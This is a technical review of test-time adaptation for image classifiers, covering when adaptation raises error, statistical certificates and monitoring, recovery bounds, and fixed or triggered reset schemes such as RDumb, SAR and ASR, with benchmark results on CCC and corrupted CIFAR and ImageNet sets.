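Adaptation lowers the source model's error from 56.25 to 25.00 per cent in deployment A but raises it from 21.00 to 52.75 per cent in deployment B. A rule that uses only the inputs cannot distinguish the two deployments, so it must adapt equally often in both. If it adapts with probability q, its expected error in B is 21 + 31.75q per cent. Keeping this within one percentage point of the source model's error requires q to be at most about 0.03, which lowers the expected error in A by less than one point, out of a possible 31.25. Collecting more unlabelled inputs of the same kind does not help.

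Real deployments often provide more information than this, such as the order in which images arrive. Jhawar and Wang compared streams of the same CIFAR-100-C images in different orders, with the same five options for each stream, including no adaptation, TestBN and Tent. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs. A selector that ignored order lost 1.25 points on average relative to the best option, while one that used order lost 0.31. The advantage disappeared on randomly generated streams, so information that helps with one kind of deployment may not help with another.

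The same paper includes a simple model in which adaptation does harm at the first step. Two equally common classes have means −μ and +μ and standard deviation σ, and new conditions shift every input by δ. The source model keeps its threshold at 0, while the adapting model moves it to the average of n unlabelled inputs. This corrects for the shift but adds sampling error. Adapting pays only if the shift exceeds a critical size of about

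√(μ² + σ²) / √n

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical shift is 0.28 for 64 inputs and 0.56 for 16. The losses on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10-C images fit this pattern.

Adaptation can increase error when class proportions change. Suppose that three quarters of the inputs become positive and nothing else changes. The average input rises from 0 to 1, so the adapting model moves its threshold to 1, and its error rises from 2.3 to 11.9 per cent. If every input had instead shifted by 1, the average would also have risen to 1, but moving the threshold to 1 would have cut the error from 8.0 to 2.3 per cent. The average alone cannot distinguish these cases, although the full distributions differ.

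A floor therefore depends on assumptions or on some labels. In *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) accept an update only if they can certify, with high probability, that it has a lower error than a fixed baseline model. Otherwise they keep the baseline. Their certificate takes the difference in error on labelled source data and adds allowances for changes in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and labels. Unlabelled data cannot supply the second allowance, so it must be assumed or checked with labels from the new conditions.

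In a toy problem with two possible inputs, the certificate accepted a useful update in all 1,000 repetitions and never accepted a harmful one. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, it rejected every update. Adapting anyway would have raised the error by up to 2.75 points in the main tests. For image networks on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, one allowance alone averaged 45.9 points, so the certificate could not accept any update. Ariq and colleagues present the image test as a diagnosis of limits, not a guarantee for neural networks. They add that bounds of this kind do not cover arbitrary continual streams.

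Monitoring has a less ambitious aim, which is to detect when a model needs retraining. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) describes adaptation as "only a temporary solution" and proposes a method that raises an alarm when the adapted model's running error reliably exceeds the source model's error on source data plus a tolerance. The probability of a false alarm over the whole stream stays below a chosen level. When labels are unavailable, the method relies on the model's uncertainty and assumes that it still separates correct predictions from wrong ones well enough.

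The alarm signals a breach but does not prevent one, and it compares the adapted model with the source model's error on clean data, not on the current stream. A running average also reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. Suppose the source error is 25 per cent, the tolerance is 5 points, and the adapted model stays at 25 per cent error for 100,000 batches, then collapses to 99.9 per cent. The running error then takes about 7,150 more batches to pass 30 per cent, even without the extra margin for statistical certainty.

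### A theory of recovery and its conditions

The 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues finds no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation, only results for particular objectives, update rules and streams. The result closest to a limit on failure time comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*. They distinguish the unsupervised loss ψ, such as entropy, which the method lowers, from the true loss ℓ, which requires labels. Their central assumption connects the gradients of the two:

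⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α · ‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

The left side is positive when a small step that lowers the unsupervised loss also lowers the true loss. The constant α, which must be above zero, measures how well the two losses align, and ζ allows for a systematic error in that alignment.

The theory also assumes that gradients have a maximum length G, that both losses are smooth, and that the unsupervised loss has a single lowest point nearby. These assumptions need to hold only within some radius of the source weights, but the adapted weights must stay inside that radius. The theory therefore assumes a drift bound rather than proving one. Zhou and colleagues argue that practical methods stay close because Tent adapts only part of the network and CoTTA restores some weights. The argument is weak for Tent, since adapting few weights does not limit how far those weights move.

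These recovery guarantees measure excess error against the model that minimises the unsupervised loss within the radius, not against the source model. If the source model has a true loss of 2.0, this comparison model 2.5 and the adapted model 2.6, the excess is only 0.1, so the adapted model counts as recovered although it is worse than the source model. Such a guarantee therefore does not ensure a minimum accuracy.

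Recovery complexity is the number of steps after a shift from which the chance that the excess exceeds ε stays at or below δ. Over time, the expected excess E_t obeys

E_t ≤ (1 − 2ηαm)^(t−1) · E_1 + ζ/(2αm) + (Lη/(4αm)) · (G² + s²C/B)

where m and L describe the curvature of the losses, s² is the variance of the gradients, B is the batch size, and C is at least 1 and grows as neighbouring images become more alike. The first term is what remains of the initial excess, and it shrinks with every step. The third comes from the size and noise of the gradients, and a smaller step size η reduces it. Neither more time nor a smaller step size reduces ζ/(2αm), the error caused by misalignment.

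The recovery guarantee applies only if ζ/(αm) is at most εδ/2. With ζ = 0.001, α = 0.2 and m = 1, a failure chance of 10 per cent allows no target for the excess below 0.1. When ζ is small enough, the number of steps needed is of the order of

C / (B · α² · ε) · log((Δ + ε)/ε)

where Δ is the size of the shift. Halving the alignment α therefore roughly quadruples the recovery time. In a one-dimensional simulation with batches of 16, recovery took 19 steps at α = 0.2, 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05. Correlated images act like a smaller batch. If C is 5, a batch of 64 carries about as much information as 13 independent images. Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this rate apart from the logarithm, so within their assumptions no method that learns from such gradients can recover much faster.

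For a whole stream of T batches with K shifts, they limit the expected share of steps spent in failure:

ρ ≤ δ + (K + 1) · τ / T

where τ is the recovery time. Suppose recovery takes 200 batches and δ is 0.05. If conditions change 50 times in a stream as long as a CCC run, the share is at most 13.7 per cent, and with 300 changes it is at most 56 per cent. Doubling both the stream and the number of shifts leaves the limit almost unchanged, so this is a true bound and not a delay. It does not restrict how bad the failures are, however. It also presupposes that the model recovers within τ steps after every shift. The recovery theorem covers a single shift from a good starting point, and Zhou and colleagues assume the rest.

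One study measured how well Tent's entropy gradient aligned with the gradient computed from the true labels. On ordinary ImageNet-C streams, the alignment was positive and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions. The study then made neighbouring images more likely to share a class, with smaller values of a parameter β giving stronger correlation.

| Label correlation | Alignment | Tent's change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved, out of 15 |
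|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.171 | +14.66 | 15 |
| β = 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.65 | 15 |
| β = 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.61 | 12 |
| β = 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 |

Under the strongest correlation, alignment turned negative and Tent lost accuracy on average, which Zhou and colleagues call a collapse. The guarantee no longer holds in this case because its central assumption fails. The sign of the alignment is more informative than its size, because CIFAR-10-C had the weakest alignment of the three datasets tested (+0.066) but the largest gain (22.96 points). These averages do not show whether poor alignment caused the collapse or appeared after the model had collapsed. Distorted batch statistics may also explain part of the accuracy loss.

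### What a finite stream can show

A bound on degradation applies to every step of every stream within its scope, so a single violation refutes it. An experiment covers only a limited number of steps on a few streams and cannot prove a bound, because a method that passes every tested step could still fail on the next batch. A proof has to rely on how the method works, as when regular resets limit drift by construction. A long test can still show that a safeguard delays failure, if the unprotected method fails earlier on the same stream.

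Average accuracy can also hide a failure that has already happened. A model that scores 40 per cent for the first 60 per cent of a stream and 0.1 per cent afterwards averages 24 per cent, more than the source model's 17.3 per cent on CCC-Medium. The drop is visible only when accuracy is plotted over time.

ETA, which is EATA without its drift penalty, gives very different results depending on the test stream. On CIN-C it scored 43.8 per cent, far above the source model, and Press and colleagues saw no decline. On CCC-Medium it scored 1.1 per cent. They attribute the difference to CIN-C's short length and uneven difficulty.

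Stream length cannot fully explain ETA's collapse. ETA averaged 1.1 per cent accuracy over 7.5 million images, or 82,500 correct answers. Even if all of these fell within the first 750,000 images, the length of CIN-C, its accuracy over that stretch would be only 11 per cent. ETA must therefore have dropped below the source model within a stretch no longer than CIN-C, on a stream with different corruptions and steadier difficulty. Length is a better explanation for CoTTA, whose accuracy was already declining on CIN-C. CoTTA averaged 34.0 per cent there and 7.7 per cent on CCC-Medium.

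The August 2026 study of CIFAR-10-C also ran a continual stream of 256 batches. The stream went through six corruptions at the highest severity, in blocks of 32 batches, and then repeated the first two. Tent scored 74.4 per cent on the first block of Gaussian noise and 76.4 per cent on the second, after 160 batches of other corruptions. On motion blur it scored 86.5 and then 86.7 per cent. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* concludes that none of the methods it tested collapsed over this stream, and lists longer streams as untested.

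The result rules out a rapid failure in that set-up, but 256 steps are only about 0.2 per cent of the steps in a CCC run. It is even weaker evidence that EATA resists collapse, because EATA's accuracy differed from TestBN's by only 0.09 points on average across the 75 separate conditions. The filter had apparently stopped most of the learning, which left the model little opportunity to collapse.

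Tent's survival on Press and colleagues' stream of 100 million CIFAR-10-C images is much stronger evidence, because that stream is 13 times as long as a CCC run. But Tent failed on the 20 CIFAR-10-C passes, which total only about 3 million images if each pass uses the full test set for every corruption.

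## Periodic resets to the source weights

A reset erases whatever the model has learned since deployment, whether it helped or not. A fixed schedule has a single setting, the number of update steps T between resets. At T = 1 the model starts from the source weights for each batch. A larger T lets the model learn for longer but also gives it more time to go wrong.

### Resetting after every input

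*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts to one image at a time. It makes several altered copies of the image, averages the model's class probabilities for them, and takes one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average. The model then classifies the original image, and the weights return to their source values before the next one. Because the entropy is computed on the average, the step also pushes the model towards the same prediction for every copy. If the model is certain that one copy shows a cat and another a dog, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69.

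Episodic Tent resets to the source weights after every batch of 64. Tent normally predicts before it updates, so the reset would erase each update before it could affect a prediction. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Tent instead predicts after the update.

Neither method can accumulate errors, but a single step adapts the model only slightly. Sójka and colleagues measured an accuracy of 25.0 per cent for MEMO on ImageNet-C, compared with 31.4 for TestBN over 20 passes. On CCC-Medium, MEMO scored about 19.3 and TestBN 27.3. On DomainNet-126, MEMO scored 53.2 per cent and the source model 54.7, so a model that carries no errors forward can still do worse than the source model. MEMO is also slow, taking 508 seconds to classify 10,000 small CIFAR images, compared with 3.4 seconds for the source model.

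### Resetting every T steps

Press and colleagues proposed a longer interval as a deliberately simple baseline, which they called RDumb. It works as follows.

1. The model starts from the source weights and recomputes the normalisation statistics from each batch of 64 images.
2. After each batch it adjusts the scales γ and shifts β with ETA's loss, an entropy loss that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions.
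3. After T = 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, every γ and β returns to its source value and the cycle begins again.

A CCC run contains 117 such resets. They take almost no compute, because a ResNet-50 has only about 53,000 adapted weights to store and copy back. When Lim and colleagues added resets to another method, the time per batch stayed at 0.125 seconds.

With plain gradient steps, these resets hold the drift limit η · G · T at 0.25 G, where G is the length of the longest gradient. Momentum raises the limit to 2.5 G at the factor of 0.9 used in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), which introduced ETA's loss. Neither limit depends on the length of the stream. Press and colleagues list plain gradient descent in their settings but the Adam optimiser in their description of the method. The figures here assume gradient descent rather than Adam.

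A reset must also clear everything else that carries information forward, or errors can carry over into the next cycle. Momentum left over from before the reset can push the restored weights by up to 0.02 G. ETA also keeps a running average of past predictions for its loss. When Hoang and colleagues tested resets, they restored the optimiser's state and the stored images along with the weights.

If a reset clears all of this, a wrong update can affect at most the next 999 steps. Each cycle then depends only on the source weights and its own images, so the hundredth cycle goes exactly as it would if the model had just been deployed. A longer stream cannot lower accuracy unless its images become harder. The results of Sójka and colleagues fit this. The table shows average accuracy (%) with batches of 64, where ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

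| Test set | Tent, 1 pass | Tent, 20 passes | RDumb, 1 pass | RDumb, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 77.8 | 20.1 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 37.3 | 11.1 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 42.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| DomainNet-126 | 58.0 | 18.4 | 58.9 | 59.0 |

### Results on CCC

RDumb averaged 49.3 per cent on CCC-Easy, 38.9 on CCC-Medium and 9.6 on CCC-Hard. These scores are 6.7, 11.0 and 2.8 points above those of TestBN, which beat the source model and Tent on all three. RDumb also beat all the more elaborate methods that Press and colleagues tested.

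Lim and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and added the same resets to EATA and three other methods. ROID repeatedly averages the adapted weights with the source weights, CMF is a variant of ROID, and PeTTA is the teacher-student method of Hoang and colleagues. Each cell shows accuracy (%) without and then with resets.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.24 → 49.47 | 19.03 → 39.42 | 0.32 → 9.77 |
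| EATA | 49.52 → 49.95 | 39.19 → 39.93 | 0.82 → 11.09 |
| ROID | 49.88 → 49.69 | 40.47 → 40.05 | 12.48 → 15.41 |
| CMF | 49.31 → 49.00 | 40.61 → 39.88 | 0.89 → 15.04 |
| PeTTA | 36.89 → 36.81 | 22.64 → 22.39 | 6.00 → 5.81 |

Resets rescued the methods that failed without them. On CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, they made little difference to the other four methods, which were already stable. EATA gained 0.4 and 0.7 points, while ROID, CMF and PeTTA lost between 0.1 and 0.7. Resets also made results easier to reproduce. ETA with resets scored within 0.6 points of the 2023 figures at all three difficulties, while ETA without resets scored 1.1 per cent on CCC-Medium in 2023 and 19.0 in 2026. When an unprotected method fails part-way through a stream, its average score depends heavily on when it fails, which small differences in code or settings can change.

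In addition to the drift limit, these gains require a method that takes longer than T steps to fail and relearns quickly after each reset, and source weights that are a reasonable starting point.

### Failure within a cycle

On four corruptions held out for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. So a reset at step 1,000 is early enough on similar data.

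On CCC-Hard, RDumb's reset every 1,000 steps often comes too late, when the adapted model is already less accurate than a freshly reset one. Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with its accuracy over the ten batches after. About 60 per cent of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The researchers also tracked how often the model predicted ten selected classes. ETA stopped predicting all ten without resets but kept predicting them with resets, though in unstable and uneven proportions.

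The clearest counterexample is ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. ROID scored 0.10 per cent on CCC-Hard both with and without resets, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. An average this low over 117 cycles means ROID failed almost immediately in each one. Lim and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity, but ETA with resets reached 4.45 per cent on the same network, so the adaptation method must be partly responsible.

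The Swin transformer that scored 8.0 per cent with resets on CCC-Hard, against 9.3 without adaptation, is a milder case. It has no batch-normalisation layers, so it is identical to the source model immediately after a reset, and the 1.3-point loss must come from adaptation between resets. Press and colleagues tested nine networks at two difficulties. RDumb fell below the source model only in this one of the 18 combinations, and only equalled it with a second network, while EATA fell below it in four.

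Small batches can also cause failure between resets. On one CCC-Easy run with two images per batch, ROID scored 0.13 per cent without resets and 5.87 with them. With four images, the scores were 16.91 and 17.85. The source model averages about 34 per cent on CCC-Easy, so resets prevented total collapse but left the model far below the baseline. They cannot repair normalisation statistics that come from two images. With one image per batch, *The Batch Size Can Be One* reports that recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs on ImageNet-C fog alone. Resetting at each change of corruption can therefore be too late, although this result does not show that collapse takes fewer than 1,000 steps.

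### The cost of relearning and the choice of T

Press and colleagues chose T on the four tuning corruptions at their highest severity. They joined these end to end, repeated the sequence up to 750,000 images, and averaged the accuracy over every order. The table shows the measured accuracy beside a rough calculation.

| T (steps) | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
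| Measured accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Accuracy if relearning were the only cost (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 47.1 | 47.2 |

The calculation assumes that a reset lowers accuracy by D points and that the model recovers them at a constant rate over 200 steps. If resets are T steps apart and T is at least 200, the average loss over a cycle is 100 · D / T points. Fitting this to the measurements at 250 and 500 steps gives a D of 8 and an accuracy of 47.6 per cent without the loss. These values also reproduce the result at 125 steps, where the model is reset before it fully recovers, and come within 0.1 points of the result at 1,000. At longer intervals, the measured accuracy is 0.6 and then 0.8 points below the calculated value, which is consistent with a slow decline after ETA's peak.

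T is easy to choose in this sweep, since every value from 500 to 2,000 scores within 0.7 points of the best. However, the test stream resembles CIN-C, on which ETA stays accurate even without resets. The sweep is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by resetting too late on a stream like CCC-Medium, where ETA fails completely. Choosing T this way also requires labelled examples of similar corruptions.

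The best interval differs on other data. Hoang and colleagues applied resets to RoTTA over 20 passes with correlated labels. Without resets, RoTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 35.5 to 84.5 per cent. With a reset every 1,000 images, it stayed between 36.5 and 36.8 per cent on every pass. They present this as RDumb's interval, but Press and colleagues reset every 1,000 steps, not every 1,000 images, so this schedule resets 64 times as often. The table shows average error (%) for three intervals.

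| Reset interval | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 31.9 | 36.6 | 44.3 |
| About one corruption or domain | 26.0 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| One full pass | 24.8 | 35.4 | 44.2 |
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |

All the schedules beat the source model. On CIFAR-100-C, however, resetting exactly when the corruption changed was the worst schedule, although it uses information that a deployed system would not have. The reason is unclear.

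A reset can also lower accuracy at first, which the average over the whole stream does not show. In the ten-batch comparison on CCC-Hard, about 40 per cent of resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average. These resets came when adaptation was going well, so they erased good weights. Across all resets, accuracy immediately afterwards was about 2 points lower, even though resetting raised ETA's average accuracy over the whole stream from 0.3 to 9.8 per cent.

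After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier best, close to the 200 steps that ETA takes to peak. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20 per cent of all steps, but they measured the delay only after harmful resets, so the share of the whole stream is nearer 9 per cent.

Resets can do more harm than good when a method is already stable without them. Lim and colleagues repeated the four hardest ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, with random durations. Without resets, ETA scored 30.6 per cent on the first pass and between 35.1 and 36.2 on all the others. With resets, it scored 30.6, 35.7 and 36.2 on the first three passes, then fell to 30.9 on the fourth. The drop recurred about every third pass because the resets came every 1,000 steps, or roughly three passes. Averaged over the stream, resets lowered ETA's score by one point.

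### Corruptions of random length

Lim and colleagues argue that fixed resets suit only benchmarks whose conditions change at regular intervals. On CCC-Medium at the middle speed, one corruption gives way to the next about every 1,060 batches, which is close to RDumb's reset interval. But the published average also includes runs where this happens about every 530 or 2,650 batches, so a coincidental match with the reset interval cannot fully explain RDumb's success.

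To test the argument, they built a variant of CCC in which each corruption lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy (%) on CCC-Hard for one ordering of the corruptions.

| Method | Regular lengths | Random lengths |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.41 | 1.83 |
| ETA with resets | 9.46 | 11.88 |
| ROID | 9.63 | 16.51 |
| ROID with resets | 14.03 | 15.99 |

Adding resets to ROID raised its accuracy by 4.4 points with regular lengths but lowered it by 0.5 points with random lengths. Lim and colleagues read this as evidence that a fixed schedule hinders adaptation when changes are hard and unpredictable. But ROID with resets scored higher on the random version than on the regular one. Resets stopped helping because ROID alone improved by almost 7 points and no longer needed them. The 0.5-point drop comes from a single ordering, and resets still raised ETA's accuracy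 by 10 points. The result is stronger evidence that a stable method does not need resets than that irregular timing makes them ineffective.

### The source weights as a starting point

Resetting a network with batch normalisation returns the learned weights to their source values, but the layers still compute μ and σ from each test batch, so every cycle starts from TestBN rather than the source model. This helps on CCC-Medium, where TestBN is about 10 points better than the source model. On DomainNet-126 with batches of 10, it lowers accuracy. Sójka and colleagues measured 51.5 per cent for RDumb, compared with 49.6 for TestBN and 54.7 for the source model, so adaptation recovered about 2 of the 5 points lost by using batch statistics.

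A weak source model also makes relearning harder, because the first updates after each reset depend on its predictions. When Sójka and colleagues added random noise to the source weights of four teacher-student methods, accuracy fell in most cases.

Resetting to the source weights also discards knowledge that would be useful later. Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C with batches of 64, CoTTA reached 52.8 per cent accuracy and RDumb 41.7. RDumb can never learn from more than 64,000 images between resets, however often the same conditions return. On CCC, RDumb did better, with 37.0 per cent against 8.3 for CoTTA. A user who does not know which kind of stream to expect has a good reason to prefer periodic resets.

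### What a schedule bounds

Fixed resets bound drift and the lifetime of an error on a stream of any length, but not the loss of accuracy within a cycle. With resets every T steps, a method that never fails during the first f steps after a reset can fail on at most 1 − f/T of the stream. With f = 800 and T = 1,000 that is 20 per cent, but for ROID on ViT-Tiny f was close to zero, so the limit was close to the whole stream. The value of f depends on the network, the batch size and the data, and a deployed system cannot measure it without labels. Shortening T makes failure within a cycle less likely but leaves less time to regain the accuracy lost at each reset. Even then, no interval guarantees a minimum accuracy, as the results for MEMO on DomainNet-126 show.

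## Resets triggered by signs of collapse

A fixed reset schedule does not depend on the state of the model, so it can erase good weights or leave a failed model running until the next reset. A trigger instead resets the model when some quantity computed from unlabelled data crosses a threshold. If the trigger works, the model keeps its weights while they are useful and is reset soon after they go wrong.

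The tradeoff is that triggered resets, unlike fixed ones, don't limit how long an error can last. A wrong update persists until the rule fires, which may never happen on some streams.

### Very low entropy

SAR's reset rule relies on the near-zero entropy that usually accompanies collapse. Niu and colleagues keep a running average e of the entropy E on the images used for updates:

e ← 0.9 · e + 0.1 · E

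When the moving average of the entropy falls below 0.2, the adapted weights return to their source values. The average reacts quickly. If it is 1.0 and the entropy suddenly drops to 0.01, the reset occurs after 16 updates.

The rule's weak point is its fixed threshold. If a model with 100 classes gives every image a probability of 0.9 for the same class and spreads the rest evenly, it has collapsed completely, but its entropy is 0.78, which is too high to trigger a reset.

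In SAR's own tests, the reset rule rarely changed the results, but some of the gains were large. On the stream sorted by class, it raised the vision transformer's score from 19.7 to 49.1 per cent on snow and from 22.1 to 48.3 per cent on frost. The scores on the other 13 corruptions did not change, so the rule apparently fired only on those two. With one image per batch, it helped only on frost. On the stream of mixed corruptions, it made no difference.

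The reset rule also failed to correct some failures. The group-normalised ResNet-50 had 9.2 per cent accuracy on elastic distortion with or without the rule, compared with 18.7 per cent for the source model. Adding the rule to Tent on the same network raised average accuracy from 22.0 to 26.1 per cent, still below the source model's 30.6. When Lim and colleagues added it to ROID on one CCC-Hard run, accuracy fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent, for reasons that are unclear.

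### Sudden changes in the predictions

A relative threshold avoids the need to know in advance how low is too low. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H and computes a drift score

z = |H − μ| / σ

The model resets when z exceeds a threshold k, set to 2.5. A variant replaces H with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current class probabilities have moved from a reference that reflects earlier predictions. Either score can trigger a full reset or a soft one, which moves every weight part of the way back:

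θ ← λ · θ₀ + (1 − λ) · θ

θ₀ stands for the source weights, and λ = 0.5 halves the drift. Mishra tested all four combinations on CCC-Medium with streams of one million images, about an eighth of a standard run. The table shows accuracy (%) by the number of images per transition step. Corruptions change fastest in the first column, which has the fewest images per step.

| Method | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Average |
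|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy score, full resets | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| KL score, full resets | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| Entropy score, soft resets | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| KL score, soft resets | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

Triggered full resets gained about five points on the fastest streams but at most half a point on the slowest. Soft resets did worse than RDumb at both slower speeds. A separate test of λ gives 44.3 per cent at λ = 0.5, which matches neither soft-reset average in the table, so the figures for soft resets may be unreliable. Accuracy with the entropy score varied with k, from 43.5 per cent at k = 2.0 to 42.8 per cent at k = 3.0, and Mishra chose the best value on the same benchmark used for the results.

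The score measures how far entropy is from its running mean, which is not a direct measure of collapse. Entropy can jump because the images change from fog to snow, even if the weights are fine. A slow decline may go undetected because the running mean follows it. Suppose the running mean gives each new batch a weight of 1 per cent, entropy falls steadily from 2 to 0 over 2,000 batches, and it fluctuates by about 0.1 between batches. The mean lags only 0.1 behind, so z stays near 1 while the model becomes fully confident in every prediction.

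Mishra gives no reset counts. If the entropy of successive batches fluctuated like independent draws from a normal distribution, it would fall more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean about once in 80 batches. One million images in batches of 64 would then trigger about 190 resets, compared with 15 for RDumb. Real entropy does not meet these assumptions, but the calculation shows that a statistical threshold triggers resets regularly even when nothing is wrong.

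### Changes in the input and estimated accuracy

A reset can also depend on changes in the data instead of the adapting model's behaviour. In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) run every batch through a frozen copy of the source model and record the mean and variance of each channel in its last block. They compare these with running averages from earlier batches, again using the KL divergence. The divergence peaks sharply when conditions change, and they reset the adapting model if the peak is more than 15 standard deviations above recent values. Because the copy never adapts, a collapse of the adapting model cannot distort the divergence.

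On sequences of 15 corruptions, this detector nearly matched an oracle that resets at every true change. It cut Tent's error from 68.4 to 31.6 per cent on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 31.3 for the oracle, and from 69.5 to 60.1 per cent on ImageNet-C, compared with 59.9. These sequences had distinct stages, but CCC blends one corruption into the next over dozens of small steps, which may never produce a peak of 15 standard deviations.

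Even perfect detection of changes in condition would not prevent a collapse within one condition. *AETTA* (2024) tests this with an oracle that detects every change. AETTA's own method estimates accuracy without labels by running the model ten times with some activations randomly switched off and measuring how often the predictions disagree. It lowers the estimate when a batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes. It resets the model if the last five estimates are lower than the five before them, or if an estimate falls below 20 per cent.

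The table shows how much each reset rule changed the accuracy (in points) of four adaptation methods on a ResNet-18, and the average change over all six methods tested.

| Reset rule | Tent | EATA | SAR | RoTTA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every batch | +33.6 | +51.3 | −7.0 | −22.6 | +5.1 |
| Entropy below 0.2 (SAR's rule) | +24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +3.7 |
| At every true change of corruption | +38.9 | +22.2 | −3.3 | −7.6 | +8.7 |
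| Falling or low estimated accuracy | +36.8 | +48.6 | −5.7 | −6.0 | +11.7 |

Resets based on estimated accuracy improved EATA by almost 49 points, so it was failing badly without them. Resets at the true changes in corruption recovered less than half of that, so much of the damage arose while the corruption stayed the same. SAR's reset rule made no difference in any of the three repetitions, which suggests that it never fired. SAR and RoTTA were more stable, and resets based on estimated accuracy made them about six points worse.

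This rule also produces false alarms. If the estimates only fluctuated at random, all of the last five would be lower than all of the previous five once in 252 batches, and smoothing makes this more common. The fixed floor of 20 per cent would be unusable on CCC-Hard, where the best ResNet-50 result is about 22 per cent, because the model would reset after a large share of its batches.

### Prediction concentration

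Lim and colleagues designed the most thoroughly tested trigger, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR). It measures how strongly a whole batch leans towards a few classes. ASR averages the logits of all the images in the batch, applies softmax to obtain one set of probabilities p̂, and computes

C_t = Σ p̂_c · log p̂_c

This is the negative entropy. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.91, when the batch's predictions are spread evenly over the classes, to 0, when they all fall on one class.

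The concentration measure depends on whether logits are averaged before or after they are converted to probabilities. Take three classes and two images with logits (10, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The average logits are (5, 0.5, 0), which give a concentration of −0.10. Converting each image's logits to probabilities before averaging gives −0.90, because the uncertain image then counts as much as the confident one. With this second method, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69 per cent. Lim and colleagues reason that confident predictions drive the updates and should therefore dominate the signal. They also stretched the differences in logit size between images until the variance had grown more than 15-fold, and accuracy on CCC-Hard changed by less than one point.

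ASR compares C_t with a moving baseline C̄ and resets when C_t > C̄. Otherwise it updates the baseline:

C̄ ← m · C̄ + (1 − m) · C_t, with m = 1 − 0.15 · (1 − φ)

The quantity φ is the share of images on which the adapted and source models disagree. The more they disagree, the more slowly the baseline moves. After each reset, the baseline returns to a starting value, which is −log 500 (about −6.21) for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet classes.

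ASR then decides how much of the network to restore. Earlier research on wrong training labels found that the damage begins in the layers nearest the output, so ASR resets a share r of the layers, counting back from the output:

r = 0.5 + 20 · (C_t − C̄), with a maximum of 1

Suppose the baseline is −6.60 and the models disagree on 80 per cent of images, so m is 0.97. A batch with a concentration of −6.70 is below the baseline, so the model continues without a reset and the baseline moves to −6.603. The next batch has a concentration of −6.59, which is 0.013 above the new baseline and triggers a reset. The share r is 0.5 + 20 × 0.013, or 0.76. If r is applied to the 53 batch-normalisation layers of a ResNet-50, the last 40 return to their source values and the 13 nearest the input keep their adapted values. An excess of 0.025 would have reset all 53 layers.

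To recover useful knowledge after a reset, ASR adds a penalty to the adaptation loss:

L = L_u + λ_F · Σ F̄_i · (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

L_u is the loss of the underlying method, θ_i is one adapted weight, θ̄_i is an average of its past adapted values, and F̄_i measures the weight's importance by averaging squared gradients (a form of Fisher information). Between resets, ASR averages weights and importance over all steps, with each step counting equally. At each reset, it merges these averages into a longer-running record, with the old record counting for 90 per cent. The coefficient λ_F is 5φ², so the pull towards past weights is strongest where the adapted and source models disagree most.

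### ASR's results on CCC

The table shows average accuracy (%) over nine runs at each difficulty. Each cell gives the result with resets every 1,000 steps, then with ASR.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 49.47 → 51.20 | 39.42 → 41.88 | 9.77 → 17.10 |
| EATA | 49.95 → 50.40 | 39.93 → 40.78 | 11.09 → 16.22 |
| ROID | 49.69 → 51.41 | 40.05 → 42.80 | 15.41 → 22.21 |
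| CMF | 49.00 → 51.04 | 39.88 → 42.03 | 15.04 → 21.04 |
| PeTTA | 36.81 → 39.36 | 22.39 → 23.51 | 5.81 → 7.27 |

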